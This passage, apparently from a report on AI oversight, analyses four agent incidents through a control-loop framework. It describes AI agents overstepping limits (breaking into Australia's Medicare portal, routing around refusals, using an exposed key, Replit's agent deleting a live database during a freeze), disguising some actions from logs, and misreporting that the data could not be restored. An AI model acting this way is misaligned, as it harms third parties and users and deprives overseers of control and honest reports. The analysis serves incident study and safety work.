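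Two disagreements remain. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had successfully disguised some of their actions, always on a small scale, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, whereas OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. These two statements may refer to different records, but an investigator relying on transcripts alone would first need to find out whether they do.

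The outside check was narrow. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and mostly examined the period from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where their text notes it. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident, so the account of what its staff knew in May and June relies on the company's own statements.

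### The Medicare portal: 88 days

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI searched its older training and test runs for similar behaviour. In one case, on 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an experimental model researching how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions gained unauthorised access to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

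IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement of 28 September at length. The model ran commands on the portal, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed anyone's medical records.

Documents that the government tabled in parliament make it possible to divide up the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets them out day by day:

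| Interval | Length | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the access on 19 June to OpenAI's internal record, made by 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI, and Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| From that record to OpenAI's e-mail of 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the e-mail to the portal going offline on 15 September | 5 days | Services Australia |

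Neither OpenAI nor the agency knew about the hack for the first 54 days. Both control loops lacked feedback, because OpenAI wasn't monitoring the run closely enough to notice and the agency's own systems didn't raise the alarm. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

The failure in the second interval was different. OpenAI now had the information, but only Services Australia could repair the portal or take it offline. When authority is divided like this, telling the other organisation is itself a control action, and OpenAI took it about a month late. It also sent the message to an address meant for security tips from the public, where staff opened it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox.

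The agency had received a polite e-mail about a vulnerability. Its staff needed to confirm that the vulnerability was real, and they rated the impact as low. An investigator should judge them by that e-mail and not by the later headlines, though five more days may look slow for a breach that reached the prime minister.

The e-mail also gave them a wrong process model. It said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the minister repeated this on 18 September. Ten days later, OpenAI's public statement listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, but for more than two weeks the agency had been told that there were no credentials to replace, and a credential has to be replaced once an outsider has read it.

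OpenAI says its models are supposed to answer such questions from published statistics, but the run evidently had no constraint that could enforce this. The portal did refuse some requests, and in Albanese's account the agent looked for a way around the refusals.

Services Australia took the portal offline, and the minister asked for its data to move to a newer government platform. The government also set up a taskforce to review how it handles incidents involving AI. Pearlman (2026) reports in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* that OpenAI apologised and that its chief strategy officer told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had introduced new measures.

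The seriousness of the incident is still disputed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Albanese calling it "obviously unacceptable" and his deputy, Richard Marles, calling its impact "relatively minor". Both could be right, since Albanese was judging the conduct and Marles the damage. The government's account of three other public websites is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's. Marles described the agents' activity there as "entirely normal", but OpenAI later said that agents had used an exposed access key to query one health agency's system and had tried and failed to bypass access controls at another institution.

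### Replit: an instruction with nothing behind it

The fourth case occurred during ordinary use of a commercial product. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with the coding agent of Replit, which sells an online programming service. He had told the agent in writing to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database. Lemkin wrote on the social network X that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

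The constraint was very clear to a human reader, but it existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent had working access to the production database. No other software checked the delete command against the freeze or could block it. Lemkin, the supervising controller, found out afterwards. Authority was the main unmet requirement. A rule that blocked changes to the production database during a freeze would have prevented the loss, however the agent interpreted its instructions.

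Feedback failed next. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and the restoration worked. If he had believed the agent, he would have lost the data permanently.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote on X that the deletion was unacceptable and should never have been possible. He announced automatic separation of development and production databases, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Both changes limit what the agent can do even if it ignores instructions.

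It is still unclear why the agent acted as it did, but the repair doesn't depend on knowing. The agent's explanation was that it had "panicked". Many people repeated this as if it were a finding, but it is no better as evidence than the agent's claim about the backup.

### The four cases side by side

| Case | Constraints | Process model | Feedback | Timeliness | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
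| Anthropic's evaluations | Unmet: no limit on where to search | Unmet: operators believed the machines were offline | Unmet: no check of the network and no live monitoring | Unmet: about three months from the earliest runs to discovery | Met once Anthropic knew |
| Hugging Face | Probably unmet: no set threshold for stopping a run | Unmet: leaders did not know that agents were cooperating | Unmet: staff saw the messages, but leaders did not learn what they meant | Unmet: eight days from the attack to the alert | Probably unmet: unclear decision rights and incomplete tools |
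| Medicare portal | Stated, but not enforced | Unmet: the agency believed that no credentials had been read | Unmet: neither organisation noticed | Unmet: 88 days until the portal went offline | Divided between two organisations |
| Replit | Stated, but only in the conversation | Unclear | Unmet: the agent gave a false report about recovery | Unmet: the user learned of the deletion afterwards | Unmet: nothing could refuse the command |

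Feedback and timeliness fail in every row, but this doesn't show that they are the weakest parts of supervising loops in general. A loop that detects a problem early usually prevents the loss, which leaves nothing to disclose. For that reason alone, a collection of disclosed losses will contain mostly late discoveries.

The cases are not independent either. Hugging Face announced its breach, and OpenAI then traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its records, and OpenAI found the Medicare access when it searched its own older runs. Three of the four rows therefore go back to Hugging Face noticing an intruder. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautions that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

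Even Anthropic's count, which includes the total number of runs, doesn't give a general rate. Six harmful runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but these were tests in which the company had told a model to attack something and switched off the usual safeguards. A shop can't use this figure to estimate how often its refund agent will go wrong, and companies that have never searched their logs have no figure.
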